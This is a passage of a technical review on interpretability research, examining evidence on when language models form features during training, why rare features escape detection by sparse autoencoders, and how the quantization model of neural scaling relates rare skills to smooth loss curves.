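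The collapse in layer 11 shows that such counts can be misleading. The number of features the autoencoder detected there fell by more than 90%, while validation loss fell steadily, so the network as a whole was still improving. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data found 38 features instead of 37. Stecher and colleagues attribute the collapse to the layer's activity, which had shrunk to about 13 effective dimensions. Their autoencoder uses 32 entries on every token and can't divide so small a space into separate features.

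The counts of births and deaths also suggest that growth ends early. Stecher and colleagues count an event once for every sampled token on which the feature fires. In the 410-million-parameter model, births outnumbered deaths by 287,000 to 115,000 between steps 1,000 and 10,000. From step 10,000 to the end of training, deaths outnumbered births by 136,000 to 82,000. Counting by tokens gives broad features more weight, so the births of many narrow features could add little to the count. Like the totals, these counts exclude features below the 0.5% activity cutoff.

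The same study shows that common features can also have little effect on the aggregate loss, so a late feature with no visible effect isn't necessarily rare. The 51 long-lived features tend to fire broadly. Removing together the 32 that had a reasonably clear meaning, such as words that open a clause, changed the loss by only 0.001 nats, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval from −0.31 to 0.17 nats). Nearly all of the increase in loss from removing the full set came from the other 19, many of which respond to fragments of characters.

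### Late features are more complex, which doesn't make them rarer

To find out which features form late, Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate 100 randomly chosen features for complexity. A feature for a single word scored 1, and one that linked varied contexts through a common theme scored 5. Features with higher ratings tended to peak later, with a correlation of 0.309. Complexity therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in peak times (0.309² is about 0.10).

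They also used fixed rules to identify familiar types of feature in the larger model. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a pair of tokens has occurred before and help the model repeat the second token, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. So did "context-sensitive" features, which fire densely within particular kinds of text. This is good evidence that some kinds of feature continue to form well into training.

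Ge and colleagues compare peak time with complexity but not with feature frequency, so none of this shows that the late features are rarer. A detector for one rare surname would get the lowest complexity rating. The rule for context-sensitive features allows them to fire on up to 2% of tokens, about 15 times the frequency of the Arabic-script feature described earlier.

More complex features may even be more common than simpler ones. Xu and colleagues distinguish features that respond to one token, such as "century", from features that cover a concept, such as user authentication. They find that token features are present from the start, while concept features form gradually. A concept feature fires on many different tokens, so it will often be more common than a feature for any one of them. In that case, the features that form later would be more common than the earlier ones.

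To measure this gradual formation, Xu and colleagues took the 25 contexts that activate a feature most strongly at the end of training. At each earlier checkpoint, they measured how similar the network's activity was across those contexts and subtracted the similarity across random contexts. For concept features, this score started low and mostly rose smoothly. For token features, it was high even in the untrained network, probably because a network with random weights already gives the same token similar activity wherever it appears. Recognising a rare word in the input may therefore need no training, but the network would still have to learn what usually follows the word to lower the loss on those tokens.

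Stecher and colleagues found some indirect evidence that later features are rarer. They link a narrow feature to a broad one when the narrow one fires mostly on tokens where the broad one is also active. In the smaller model, the share of active features linked to long-lived ones grew from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end of training. On average, the linked features fired on 4.4 times fewer tokens than the unlinked ones. Of the features present at step 1,000, 43% of the broadest quarter survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter.

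This pattern could mean that the network learns broad categories first and adds specific cases later, but matching errors would produce much the same pattern. Whenever the method loses track of a narrow feature, it records a new birth, so narrow features will seem younger than they are. When Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other random initialisations, the number of long-lived features changed by at most 12%. This supports their findings about the broad features but leaves the ages of the narrow ones uncertain.

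A crosscoder would allow a better test, because it gives every feature a single record of activity. One could measure the fraction of tokens on which each feature fires, find the first snapshot where its decoder norm passes a threshold, and compare the two among features of similar complexity. The sample would have to be large, because a feature that fires on one in a million tokens would probably not fire at all in a sample of 20,000. It would fire about 100 times in 100 million tokens, the number Ge and colleagues analysed for their context-sensitive features.

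### Neurons with a large effect on rare words

Two studies from 2025 start from rare tokens and look for the neurons that matter to them. Both examine the last hidden layer before the output, and both measure a neuron's influence by mean ablation, which holds the neuron at its average activity and leaves everything else alone. If *n_i* is the neuron's activity, *n̄_i* its average and **w**_i the vector it adds to the network's state **h**, the altered state is

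**h̃** = **h** + (*n̄_i* − *n_i*) **w**_i

The neuron's influence, Δ(*i*), is the average absolute change in the loss over a set of rare tokens when the neuron is ablated. If ablation raises the loss on one token by 0.3 nats and lowers it on another by 0.1, the influence over those two tokens is 0.2 nats. Neurons that make rare tokens more likely and neurons that suppress them can therefore both have high influence.

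*Emergent Specialization* applies this measure to 25,088 tokens of web text, keeping only correctly spelled English words whose frequency is below the median for the vocabulary. Ranking the neurons by influence and plotting both quantities on logarithmic axes gives a curve with three regimes. Over the middle stretch, influence follows a power law in the rank *r*:

ln Δ(*r*) ≈ −κ ln *r* + β

The top-ranked neurons lie above this line and form what the study calls a plateau, which is unrelated to a plateau in the training loss. At the bottom of the ranking, influence decays faster than the power law predicts. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the top group contains 1.7% of the neurons, the middle about 11%, and the bottom 87.4%.

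The top group forms gradually. The study fits the power law at different checkpoints and measures how far the most influential neurons rise above it. Early in training they hardly deviate, so a single power law describes all but the least influential neurons. Later the first few neurons rise above the fit, and by the latest checkpoints roughly the top 20 do. The boundary between the middle and bottom groups also sharpens with training. Since β accounts for any general increase in influence, the growing gap means these neurons are becoming more influential relative to the rest of the layer.

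Among the language model results, this is the clearest sign of continued specialisation late in training, and it involves rare tokens directly. But the study selects neurons by their effect and doesn't test whether they match a nameable concept, so they don't count as interpretable neurons in the sense used here. There are also far too few for each to represent a different rare word: about 70 neurons (1.7% of the layer's 4,096), compared with about 25,000 tokens below the median frequency in Pythia's vocabulary. Each neuron must therefore affect many rare words, perhaps by making them all more or less likely together. Such a neuron could be active on a large share of tokens, in which case it wouldn't represent a rare feature.

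In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) added a comparison with common tokens. They studied larger Pythia and GPT-2 models and defined rare tokens more strictly, as those below the 15th percentile of frequency. When they ranked neurons by influence, about 1% formed a top group for rare tokens, but no such group appeared for tokens above the cutoff. This suggests that the top group is specific to rare tokens and isn't a general result of ranking neurons this way.

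Liu and colleagues also found that the neurons in this group tend to act together. In the Pythia models, describing 95% of the variation in their activity took 0.72 to 0.79 dimensions per neuron, compared with 0.88 or 0.89 for randomly chosen neurons. The difference is moderate, but it fits neurons that share a function better than it fits independent detectors.

Before selecting their rare tokens, they removed the very rarest, which behaved inconsistently across analyses. If the rarity explanation is right, these tokens should be learned last, so their behaviour would have been especially informative. The abstract also mentions gradual specialisation during training, but the reported results describe finished models, so the evidence on timing comes from *Emergent Specialization*.

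### The output layer reorganises early

Everything that these studies measure through the loss also depends on the unembedding matrix, or readout, which turns the network's final state into a score for each token. If token *v* has the row **u**_v in this matrix, its score is **h** · **u**_v. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δ**h** · **u**_v + **h** · Δ**u**_v + Δ**h** · Δ**u**_v

A prediction can therefore improve because the network's state contains more information, because the readout has learned to use information already in the state, or because both changed together. He et al. give an example from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model ranks the wrong verb, "is", above "are". When they apply the readout from the end of training to the same state, "are" ranks above "is".

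They tracked the readout by training a crosscoder on its weights at 32 checkpoints. Each token in the vocabulary has one row in the readout and counts equally, however rarely it occurs in text, which removes one of the usual disadvantages of rare tokens. The crosscoders explained 81 to 92% of the variance in the readouts of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, an open model with a different design. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganised between 0.4 and 1.1% of the way through training (roughly steps 570 to 1,570). Broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, also became detectable in its rows during this period. The period overlaps with the turning point that Ge and colleagues found in the middle layers, which is further evidence of early settling.

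How fast the readout learns also affects when a skill seems to appear. He and colleagues trained models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a higher rate, the readout developed earlier and the models' outputs reflected the information in their states sooner, while the final loss hardly changed. They trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

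The late growth of the rare-token neurons could have a similar cause. Ablating a neuron changes the score of token *v* by roughly (*n̄_i* − *n_i*) **w**_i · **u**_v, ignoring the normalisation step before the readout. This effect can grow because the neuron changes or because the token's row of the readout, **u**_v, changes. As He and colleagues explain, each training example pulls the row of the correct next token toward the network's state and pushes the other rows away. A rare token is seldom the correct next token, so its row might still be developing long after the readout as a whole has settled. Repeating the ablations on early checkpoints, with the final readout substituted for their own, would help to separate the two causes. If the top group of neurons already stood out in that test, much of its apparent late growth would come from the readout.

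## Why rare features are hard to detect

The evidence that most features form early in training comes from features that autoencoders can detect, which are mostly common ones. A feature that appears once in a million tokens could form at any point in training without changing the number of features counted. Researchers leave out dictionary entries that fire too rarely, and an autoencoder of limited size learns common features first. Lowering the frequency cutoff or enlarging the dictionary brings in rarer features, but also more entries that correspond to nothing the network has learned.

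### Cutoffs and sample sizes

A trained autoencoder usually contains many entries that never or almost never fire, so researchers who count features need a cutoff for excluding them. Stecher and colleagues exclude entries that fire on less than 0.5% of tokens, and Järve and colleagues exclude those that fire on less than 0.1% of pictures. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) use a much lower cutoff of 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens, or about 0.008%.

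Such rules are reasonable, since two or three firings are too few to establish what an entry responds to. But they exclude very rare features almost automatically. If a feature has frequency *q*, a sample of *n* tokens contains it *nq* times on average, and the probability that it appears at least once is about 1 − exp(−*nq*). The table applies these formulas to a feature present in one in a million tokens or pictures. Mixed 10, a second dataset that Järve and colleagues used, groups ImageNet pictures into broad classes.

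| Study | Sample | Firings required | Expected firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stecher and colleagues | 20,000 tokens | 100 | 0.02 |
| Järve and colleagues, ImageNet | 50,000 pictures | 51 | 0.05 |
| Järve and colleagues, Mixed 10 | 2,700 pictures | 3 | 0.003 |
| Lim and colleagues | 1.31 million tokens | 100 | 1.3 |

The feature has a 2% chance of appearing in the 20,000 tokens. A sample would need about 3 million tokens to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. Real text would require more, because rare words come in clusters. A surname, for example, may occur thirty times in one document and nowhere else.

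Lowering the cutoff wouldn't solve the problem for Stecher and colleagues, because they trained each autoencoder on only 128,000 to 256,000 tokens (their paper implies both figures). A one-in-a-million feature has a 12% to 23% chance of appearing anywhere in that data, so the autoencoder usually has no example to learn from.

The study's cutoff is also high for the size of its dictionaries. At most 32 entries per layer fire on any token, and the smaller model has 49,152 entries per layer. If they all fired equally often, each would fire on at most 0.065% of tokens, and the study would count them all as dead. At the end of training, 2,408 entries across four layers, or 1.2% of the total, pass the cutoff. Many of the others may really be dead, but the count includes only the entries that fire on the most tokens. Even the narrowest group of features in the larger model has a median frequency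 of 0.9%, about seven times that of the Arabic-script feature.

Taken literally, the vision cutoff excludes a perfect detector for a single ImageNet class. The 50,000 test pictures include exactly 50 from each class, so such a detector would fire on 0.1% of them and miss the cutoff by one picture. A class-specific feature passes only if it also fires on some pictures from other classes. The dictionary is also too small to have one entry per class, as Järve and colleagues acknowledge. With an average of 32 entries active per picture, the average entry fires on 3.3% of pictures.

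### Why a fixed dictionary favours common features

An autoencoder with plenty of data would still learn common features first. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show why by treating training as a problem of dividing up entries. Let *p_i* be the frequency of feature *i*, *n_i* the number of entries that represent it, and *L_i*(*n_i*) the autoencoder's loss on that feature when it is present. For a dictionary of *N* entries, training then amounts to minimising

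Σ_i *p_i* *L_i*(*n_i*), subject to Σ_i *n_i* = *N*

In the simplest case, a feature is either present or absent. When it is present, the loss is 1 if the dictionary has no entry for it and λ if it does, where λ is the small penalty for using an entry. Giving feature *i* an entry therefore reduces the average loss by *p_i*(1 − λ), where *p_i* is the probability that the feature is present, so the best dictionary of *N* entries holds the *N* most common features. An entry for Arabic script reduces the average loss 1,300 times as much as an entry for something that appears once in a million tokens. This calculation assumes that each entry serves only one feature and that the features' directions don't overlap, neither of which is quite true in practice.

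As evidence, Michaud and colleagues cite *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers trained autoencoders on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders learned features for concepts approximately in order of how often the concepts occur. The frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the *i*-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. A concept that is 100 times rarer is therefore 100 times further down the ranking, so an autoencoder's dictionary must be about 100 times larger to include it.

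The factor changes if frequencies fall at a different rate. If *p_i* is proportional to *i*^(−(1+α)), reaching features 100 times rarer takes 100^(1/(1+α)) times as many dictionary entries, or about 22 times as many when α is 0.5. Michaud and colleagues suggest that α is between 0.5 and 0.7, based on how quickly firing frequencies fall in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. But the slopes they report, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative in this formula, and the dictionary would then have to grow by more than 100 times. These estimates all assume that entries correspond one-to-one with features.

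Common features can also take up more than one entry, because some are better described as a curve or surface than as a single direction. For example, a network might arrange the days of the week in a circle. An autoencoder can then keep reducing its loss by covering the circle with more entries, each for a smaller arc. If the loss on such a feature falls as *n*^(−β), with β smaller than α, this can reduce the loss more than adding rare features does. In a simulation with one such feature, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

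Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real autoencoders behave this way. When they let the strength of the feature vary, as it seems to in real networks, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from more entries after about two per dimension. They consider this the strongest argument against the problem occurring in real autoencoders. The simpler bias toward frequent features doesn't depend on whether this problem occurs.

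This bias matters for studies of training because a feature that forms late in training and is rarer than the dictionary's least common entry will probably not get an entry. Its contribution stays in the reconstruction error. In the vision transformer, that error was higher at later checkpoints and in deeper layers. Järve and colleagues suggest that the representations had become more complex. A growing number of features without entries would also raise the error, as would autoencoders that needed longer training, since the researchers trained each one for a fixed 150 passes.

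### How many features might be missing

In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, roughly estimates how many features Claude has. His team had trained an autoencoder that found 13 million features, including some for individual neighbourhoods of San Francisco. It found none for the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, though Claude could answer questions about them. Olah assumes each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times more features, or over a billion, with the additional ones correspondingly rarer.

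Olah calls these features a kind of "dark matter" because researchers can infer them from the model's knowledge but can't observe them directly. In a similar example, Claude could identify Olah, but the autoencoder had no feature for him. There may also be very many features for memorised passages of text. Olah thinks it may be effectively impossible to find features below a certain frequency unless someone develops a far more efficient method.

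The argument is informal, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the collection like remarks at a lab meeting. Its weakest step is inferring that a model has a feature for something because it knows about it. A model might answer a question about a coffee shop by combining features for the neighbourhood, for cafés and for the words in the name, without having a feature for that shop. The argument does establish that 13 million isn't a natural upper limit, and that failing to find a feature in a dictionary is poor evidence that the network lacks it.

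The same collection includes an example of how much text rare concepts require. To measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, Anthropic researchers had Claude search 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for four concepts. The snippets totaled about 20 million tokens, a thousand times the sample that Stecher and colleagues used, but included too few relevant passages to test the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. People surely write about the bridge more often than about any one coffee shop.

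### Entries that look like rare features

Lower cutoffs and larger dictionaries would include more rare entries, but an entry that seldom fires may not be a rare feature. In one early replication of the work by Bricken and colleagues, about 60% of the entries fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These entries had no apparent meaning, and removing them barely affected how well the autoencoder's output could replace the original activity. Nearly all of them detected the same direction, so they often fired together. Counting each one as a rare feature would have more than doubled the total without adding real information about the network.

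One suggested explanation is that these entries are gradually dying. The sparsity penalty makes an entry that isn't useful fire less and less often, so its frequency at any moment reflects only how long it has been declining. If so, the frequencies should keep falling, but in the replication they drifted upward late in the autoencoder's training, which counts against the explanation, at least in that run. A second autoencoder with different starting weights found the same shared direction, so an entry can recur across autoencoders without having a meaning that anyone can identify.

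Recurrence is still a useful test, because a feature the network really represents should not depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. For each feature in one autoencoder, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a match. They called a feature stable if the share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%.

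About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The unstable features were rarer, with a mean frequency of 0.18%, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to surface details. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features but only 11% of the stable ones. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

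On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. At that rate, researchers who train a new autoencoder on each checkpoint could record many false births and deaths. Stecher and colleagues match features by their activity instead of their direction, so the exact figure won't apply to their work. But they also trained on far less data, which would probably make their autoencoders less consistent.

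The unstable features fire less often than the stable ones, but their rarity doesn't explain why removing them has such a small effect on GPT-2's next-token loss. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, so that both groups contributed a similar total amount of activity, and fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2. Removing the unstable features still raised the loss much less. A useful rare feature should matter a great deal on the few tokens where it fires, and on average these features did not.

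Individual unstable features seldom recur, but together they occupy much the same region of the layer's activity space in every autoencoder, so they are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a shared plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features they found in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. The network may therefore represent something real in the region that unstable features occupy, which each autoencoder divides up differently.

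Lim and colleagues give more reason not to equate rare with unstable. They trained three autoencoders for each of three settings on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the others. The share of stable features was 64.2% with 64 entries active per token, 55.7% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. Dead entries explain only part of the drop at 256, because even among the entries that fired, only about 16% were stable. The share of stable features thus depends heavily on how many active entries the researcher chooses to allow.

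Lim and colleagues also tested how well simple statistics predict stability. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Firing frequency alone reached only 0.610. A feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary reached 0.816. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, which was the opposite of what they had expected. They also compared the activity of matched features to check that the matches were genuine, and found that these features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

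Lim and colleagues found that frequency predicted stability no better than chance in GPT-2 Small. This is compatible with the large difference in mean frequency that Gerasimov and colleagues found between stable and unstable features in GPT-2, because a few very common stable features can raise the mean without affecting how most features rank by frequency. Lim and colleagues also excluded entries with fewer than 100 firings, so their test provides little evidence about the rarest ones.

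The seed test can also fail for rare features when a dictionary barely has room for them. Such a feature might get an entry in one autoencoder but not in another trained from a different seed. It would then look unstable even though the network represents it, so a strict stability test would again remove real rare features before common ones.

### Untrained networks

Autoencoders also find features in untrained networks. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) obtained plausible automatic explanations from autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same in a random GPT-2. An explanation's score depends on how well it predicts when an autoencoder entry fires, so it can score well even if the network has learned nothing. For example, "fires on the word *century*" can accurately describe an entry that responds to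 that single word in an untrained model.

The seed test did separate the two networks. A large share of features in the trained GPT-2 stayed stable over a wide range of matching thresholds, while almost none did in the random network. Plausible explanations alone are therefore weak evidence that the network learned a feature.

In Stecher and colleagues' study, the untrained network has more active features than the finished model, so a high count of active features is not by itself evidence of learning. The number of features whose activity contains that of at least ten narrower ones rises from 190 in the untrained network to 751 at step 1,000, so training clearly adds something that random weights don't provide. This number falls to 254 by the end of training, partly because the last of the four layers no longer contributes any such features.

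### What a credible count of late features needs

A count of late features should use the same dictionary size at every checkpoint, since a larger dictionary captures rarer features even if the network has not changed. Researchers should also report the reconstruction error, because a constant count with a rising error could mean that the dictionary is full. Repeating the count with a much larger dictionary would help test this. If the larger dictionary shows more growth late in training, and the additional entries recur across seeds, the smaller one was probably missing late features.

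Researchers should report the cutoff together with the number of tokens used to train the autoencoder and the number used for counting. The meaning of "no new features after step 10,000" depends on whether the cutoff is 0.5% or one in a million. Researchers should also run the same procedure on the untrained network, with the same cutoff, so that readers can subtract what random weights produce.

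Finally, a causal test should show that the network uses the new features. Stecher and colleagues compared the 51 long-lived features with 52 others that fire about as often but have no narrower features linked to them. In the smaller model, removing the comparison group changed the loss by −0.01 nats (95% interval −0.17 to 0.12). In the larger model, removing a similar group raised the loss by 0.24 nats, about half the effect of removing the long-lived features. A result from one model is not enough to dismiss a class of features.

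For rare features, the test also has to use the loss on the tokens where each feature fires, not the aggregate loss. If 50 features each fired on one token in a million and each lowered the loss there by 5 nats, removing all of them would raise the aggregate loss by 0.00025 nats, about a thousandth of the width of that interval. For very rare concepts, researchers could find the relevant tokens by searching for texts about the concept instead of sampling at random, as long as they also include similar texts where the feature should not fire.

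## Why a rare feature barely changes the average loss

Because the aggregate loss weights each kind of token by how often it occurs, learning a feature with frequency *q* that saves *s* nats per occurrence lowers it by

Δ*L* = *q* × *s*

Suppose a feature is present in one token in a million and lowers the loss there by 2 nats. This makes the correct token about seven times as probable in those cases, but lowers the average loss by only 0.000002 nats. Ten thousand such features, acting on different tokens, would lower it by 0.02 nats, which is still hard to see on a full training curve.

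A single feature's effect is also far smaller than the noise in an ordinary evaluation. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats (an illustrative figure), the average over 10 million independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.001 nats, nearly 500 times the effect of the feature. Testing two checkpoints on the same tokens removes much of this noise, but every other change in the network between those checkpoints also affects the difference in loss.

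A rare feature can reduce the loss more per use than a common one, but not by enough to make up for its rarity. If a network predicts a token using only the token's overall frequency *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. For a one-in-a-million token this is 13.8 nats, so even a feature that predicted the token perfectly would lower the average loss by only 0.000014 nats. For a token ten times rarer, a feature could reduce the loss by at most 16.1 nats per use, only 17% more.

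### Adding up many features

The combined effect of many features depends on how their frequencies are distributed. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that frequencies follow a power law. They propose that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill. It may need several features, but the arithmetic is the same for quanta and features. The later analysis of autoencoders by Michaud and colleagues has the same form, with features as the quanta.

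Rank the quanta from the most to the least used. The model assumes that the *k*-th has the frequency

*p_k* = *k*^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α)

where α is positive and ζ(1+α) is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. It also assumes that predicting each token depends on a single quantum. The average loss on a quantum's tokens is *b* before the network learns it and *a* afterwards. If the network has learned the *n* most common quanta, the aggregate loss is

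*L_n* = Σ_{k≤n} *a p_k* + Σ_{k>n} *b p_k* = *a* + (*b* − *a*) Σ_{k>n} *p_k*

The last sum is the total frequency of everything the network hasn't learned yet. Approximating it by an integral gives *n*^(−α) / (α ζ(1+α)), so the excess loss, *L_n* − *a*, is proportional to *n*^(−α).

The remaining step relates *n* to the amount of training. Suppose the network learns a quantum once it has seen it τ times. After *D* tokens, quantum *k* has occurred about *D p_k* times, so the rarest quantum learned so far is the one for which *D p_n* = τ. Solving for *n* gives

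*n* ∝ *D*^(1/(1+α)) and *L_n* − *a* ∝ *D*^(−α/(1+α))

The table shows what these formulas predict for several values of α.

| α | Quanta learned, 2× data | Excess loss, 2× data | Quanta learned, 10× data | Excess loss, 10× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.94× | −3% | 9.0× | −10% |
| 0.1 | 1.88× | −6% | 8.1× | −19% |
| 0.5 | 1.59× | −21% | 4.6× | −54% |
| 1 | 1.41× | −29% | 3.2× | −68% |

With α = 0.1, a network that learns 100 features in the first half of a run learns another 88 in the second half, while the excess loss falls by only 6%. (The first section's illustration gave 7% because 0.1 was the exponent of the loss curve itself. Here the curve's exponent is 0.1/1.1, or 0.091.)

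It's uncertain which row best describes real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents of 0.037 to 0.06 for the training curves of Pythia models, which correspond to an α of about 0.04 to 0.06. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports an exponent of about 0.5 for two-layer transformers trained on increasing amounts of text, which corresponds to an α of 1. Much of the difference may come from how the researchers treated the floor. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate floor for each model size, and show that leaving the floor out can make an exponent appear less than half its true size. If their figure is closer to the truth for a model of fixed size, the model's loss curve flattens largely because it is approaching the lowest loss that model can reach, and the model gains fewer late features than the α = 0.1 row suggests.

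Rare features can together account for a large share of the loss, even though each one has a negligible effect. With α = 0.1, a network that has learned the million most common quanta still has about 24% of the original excess loss left. All of that remaining loss comes from quanta rarer than the millionth, which occurs only once in about 42 million tokens.

The quantization model predicts that the loss keeps falling slowly with more data as long as some quanta remain to be learned. If the list of quanta is finite and the network learns them all, the loss becomes flat, but the network also stops gaining quanta. The model therefore can't explain features that keep forming under a truly constant loss, though it can explain a curve that looks flat over a short stretch. For example, if the excess loss is 1 nat and α is 0.1, training on 1% more data lowers the loss by 0.0009 nats, about the same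 as the sampling error calculated above, while the number of quanta grows by 0.9%.

### Sudden steps under a smooth curve

If a network learns each quantum all at once, its loss falls in steps. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has conjectured that most circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out a particular computation, form suddenly. He thinks the loss curve is still fairly smooth because each circuit contributes so little to overall performance. Michaud and colleagues cite an early version of this idea as a strong influence on their work.

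In the quantization model, the steps also shrink as training goes on. A quantum learned after *D* tokens has a frequency of τ/*D*, so learning it lowers the aggregate loss by *s*τ/*D*. If τ is 1,000 and *s* is 2 nats, each step lowers the loss by 0.000002 nats after a billion tokens and by 0.00000002 nats after 100 billion. Individual steps would therefore be hardest to see late in training, where the curve is flattest.

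Michaud and colleagues tested the averaging on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4. Each input specifies a subtask and contains a string of 100 bits, and the network has to compute whether the number of ones at three positions, which depend on the subtask, is odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the mean loss fell smoothly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency.

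Michaud and colleagues built the dataset to satisfy the model's assumptions, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not that language has this structure. Even on this dataset, the results didn't fully match the theory. The loss fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29, because the extra time needed to learn rare subtasks was less than the theory predicted from their rarity. The number of subtasks learned from a given amount of data was close to the prediction, as long as the count included those learned after test loss reached its minimum.

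Some evidence also points to hidden transitions in language models. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) examines a version of the language model BERT in which researchers suppressed attention patterns that follow sentence syntax. Performance on phrases improved in clear jumps, first for the longest contexts and then for progressively shorter ones, while the validation loss declined smoothly. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), the accuracy of a toy model with several attention heads improves smoothly even though measurements of its circuits change abruptly.

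Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such transitions without deciding in advance which skills to test. Their method, POLCA, breaks down changes in the loss along different directions in weight space, then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. On synthetic arithmetic and English text, it found groups of examples that correspond to interpretable breakthroughs. They argue that breakthroughs happen often throughout training and that averaging the loss into one number hides them. This supports Nanda's conjecture, but averaging can hide a common skill that reduces the loss only slightly per use as easily as it can hide a rare one.

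The quantization model's prediction for the loss curve doesn't depend on sudden learning. Suppose the excess loss on a quantum's tokens falls gradually, following some function *g* of the number of times the network has seen it. The aggregate excess is then Σ_k *p_k* *g*(*D p_k*). Replacing the sum with an integral over *k* and substituting *u* = *k D*^(−1/(1+α)) takes *D* out of the integral:

Σ_k *p_k* *g*(*D p_k*) ∝ *D*^(−α/(1+α))

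This holds for any *g* that falls fast enough, so sudden and gradual learning give the same exponent. The rarity explanation can therefore hold even if quanta are not discrete. Michaud and colleagues consider discreteness probably their riskiest assumption. For the same reason, a smooth loss curve is not evidence of hidden jumps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

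### A circuit common enough to see

Induction heads show what happens when a network learns something it can use very often. They are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They do the same kind of copying as the induction features described earlier. For example, after a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears.

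Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured how much a model benefits from context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a bump, the only place where it didn't flatten steadily. Models with one layer can't form induction heads, and their loss curves had no bump. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models learned to use context in the same way.

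The induction-head bump is visible in the loss curve because text constantly repeats names and phrases. If, for example, induction heads saved 0.5 nats on a fifth of all tokens, the average loss would fall by 0.1 nats, as much as 50,000 of the one-in-a-million features would lower it together. Olsson and colleagues note that the emergence of arithmetic, by contrast, would be "microscopic" on the loss curve.

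Their examples also show why *s* has to be a net saving. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the model became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A feature can therefore change the loss on individual tokens a lot but the average only a little, because the increases and decreases partly cancel out.

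The bump comes early, about 1 to 2% of the way through training for large models. The lack of a similar bump later suggests that no other circuit with such a large *q* × *s* appears as abruptly. This doesn't show that later circuits are rare, because *s* could be small instead, as it seems to be for some of the broad features that Stecher and colleagues removed from Pythia.

### Evidence from individual tokens

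To test the quantization model on language models, Michaud and colleagues ran Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens and recorded the loss on each token. If capacity limits how many quanta a model can hold, the excess loss should fall as a power law in model size, with exponent α. The mean loss of the first six models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh and largest model didn't fit the trend. An α of 0.083 implies an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, somewhat steeper than the 0.037 to 0.06 they measured. They also compared exponents from many other studies and found the data too messy to support or contradict the model.

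In the language models, losses close to zero were by far the most common, and they became more common with both model size and training, as expected if models solve a growing share of tokens completely. But most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, or about 3.5 to 7 nats. Some of these tokens may depend on rare skills the model lacks and others may be unpredictable, but one can't tell which from the distribution of losses. The losses also didn't cluster around two values, solved and unsolved, as they do in the artificial problem.

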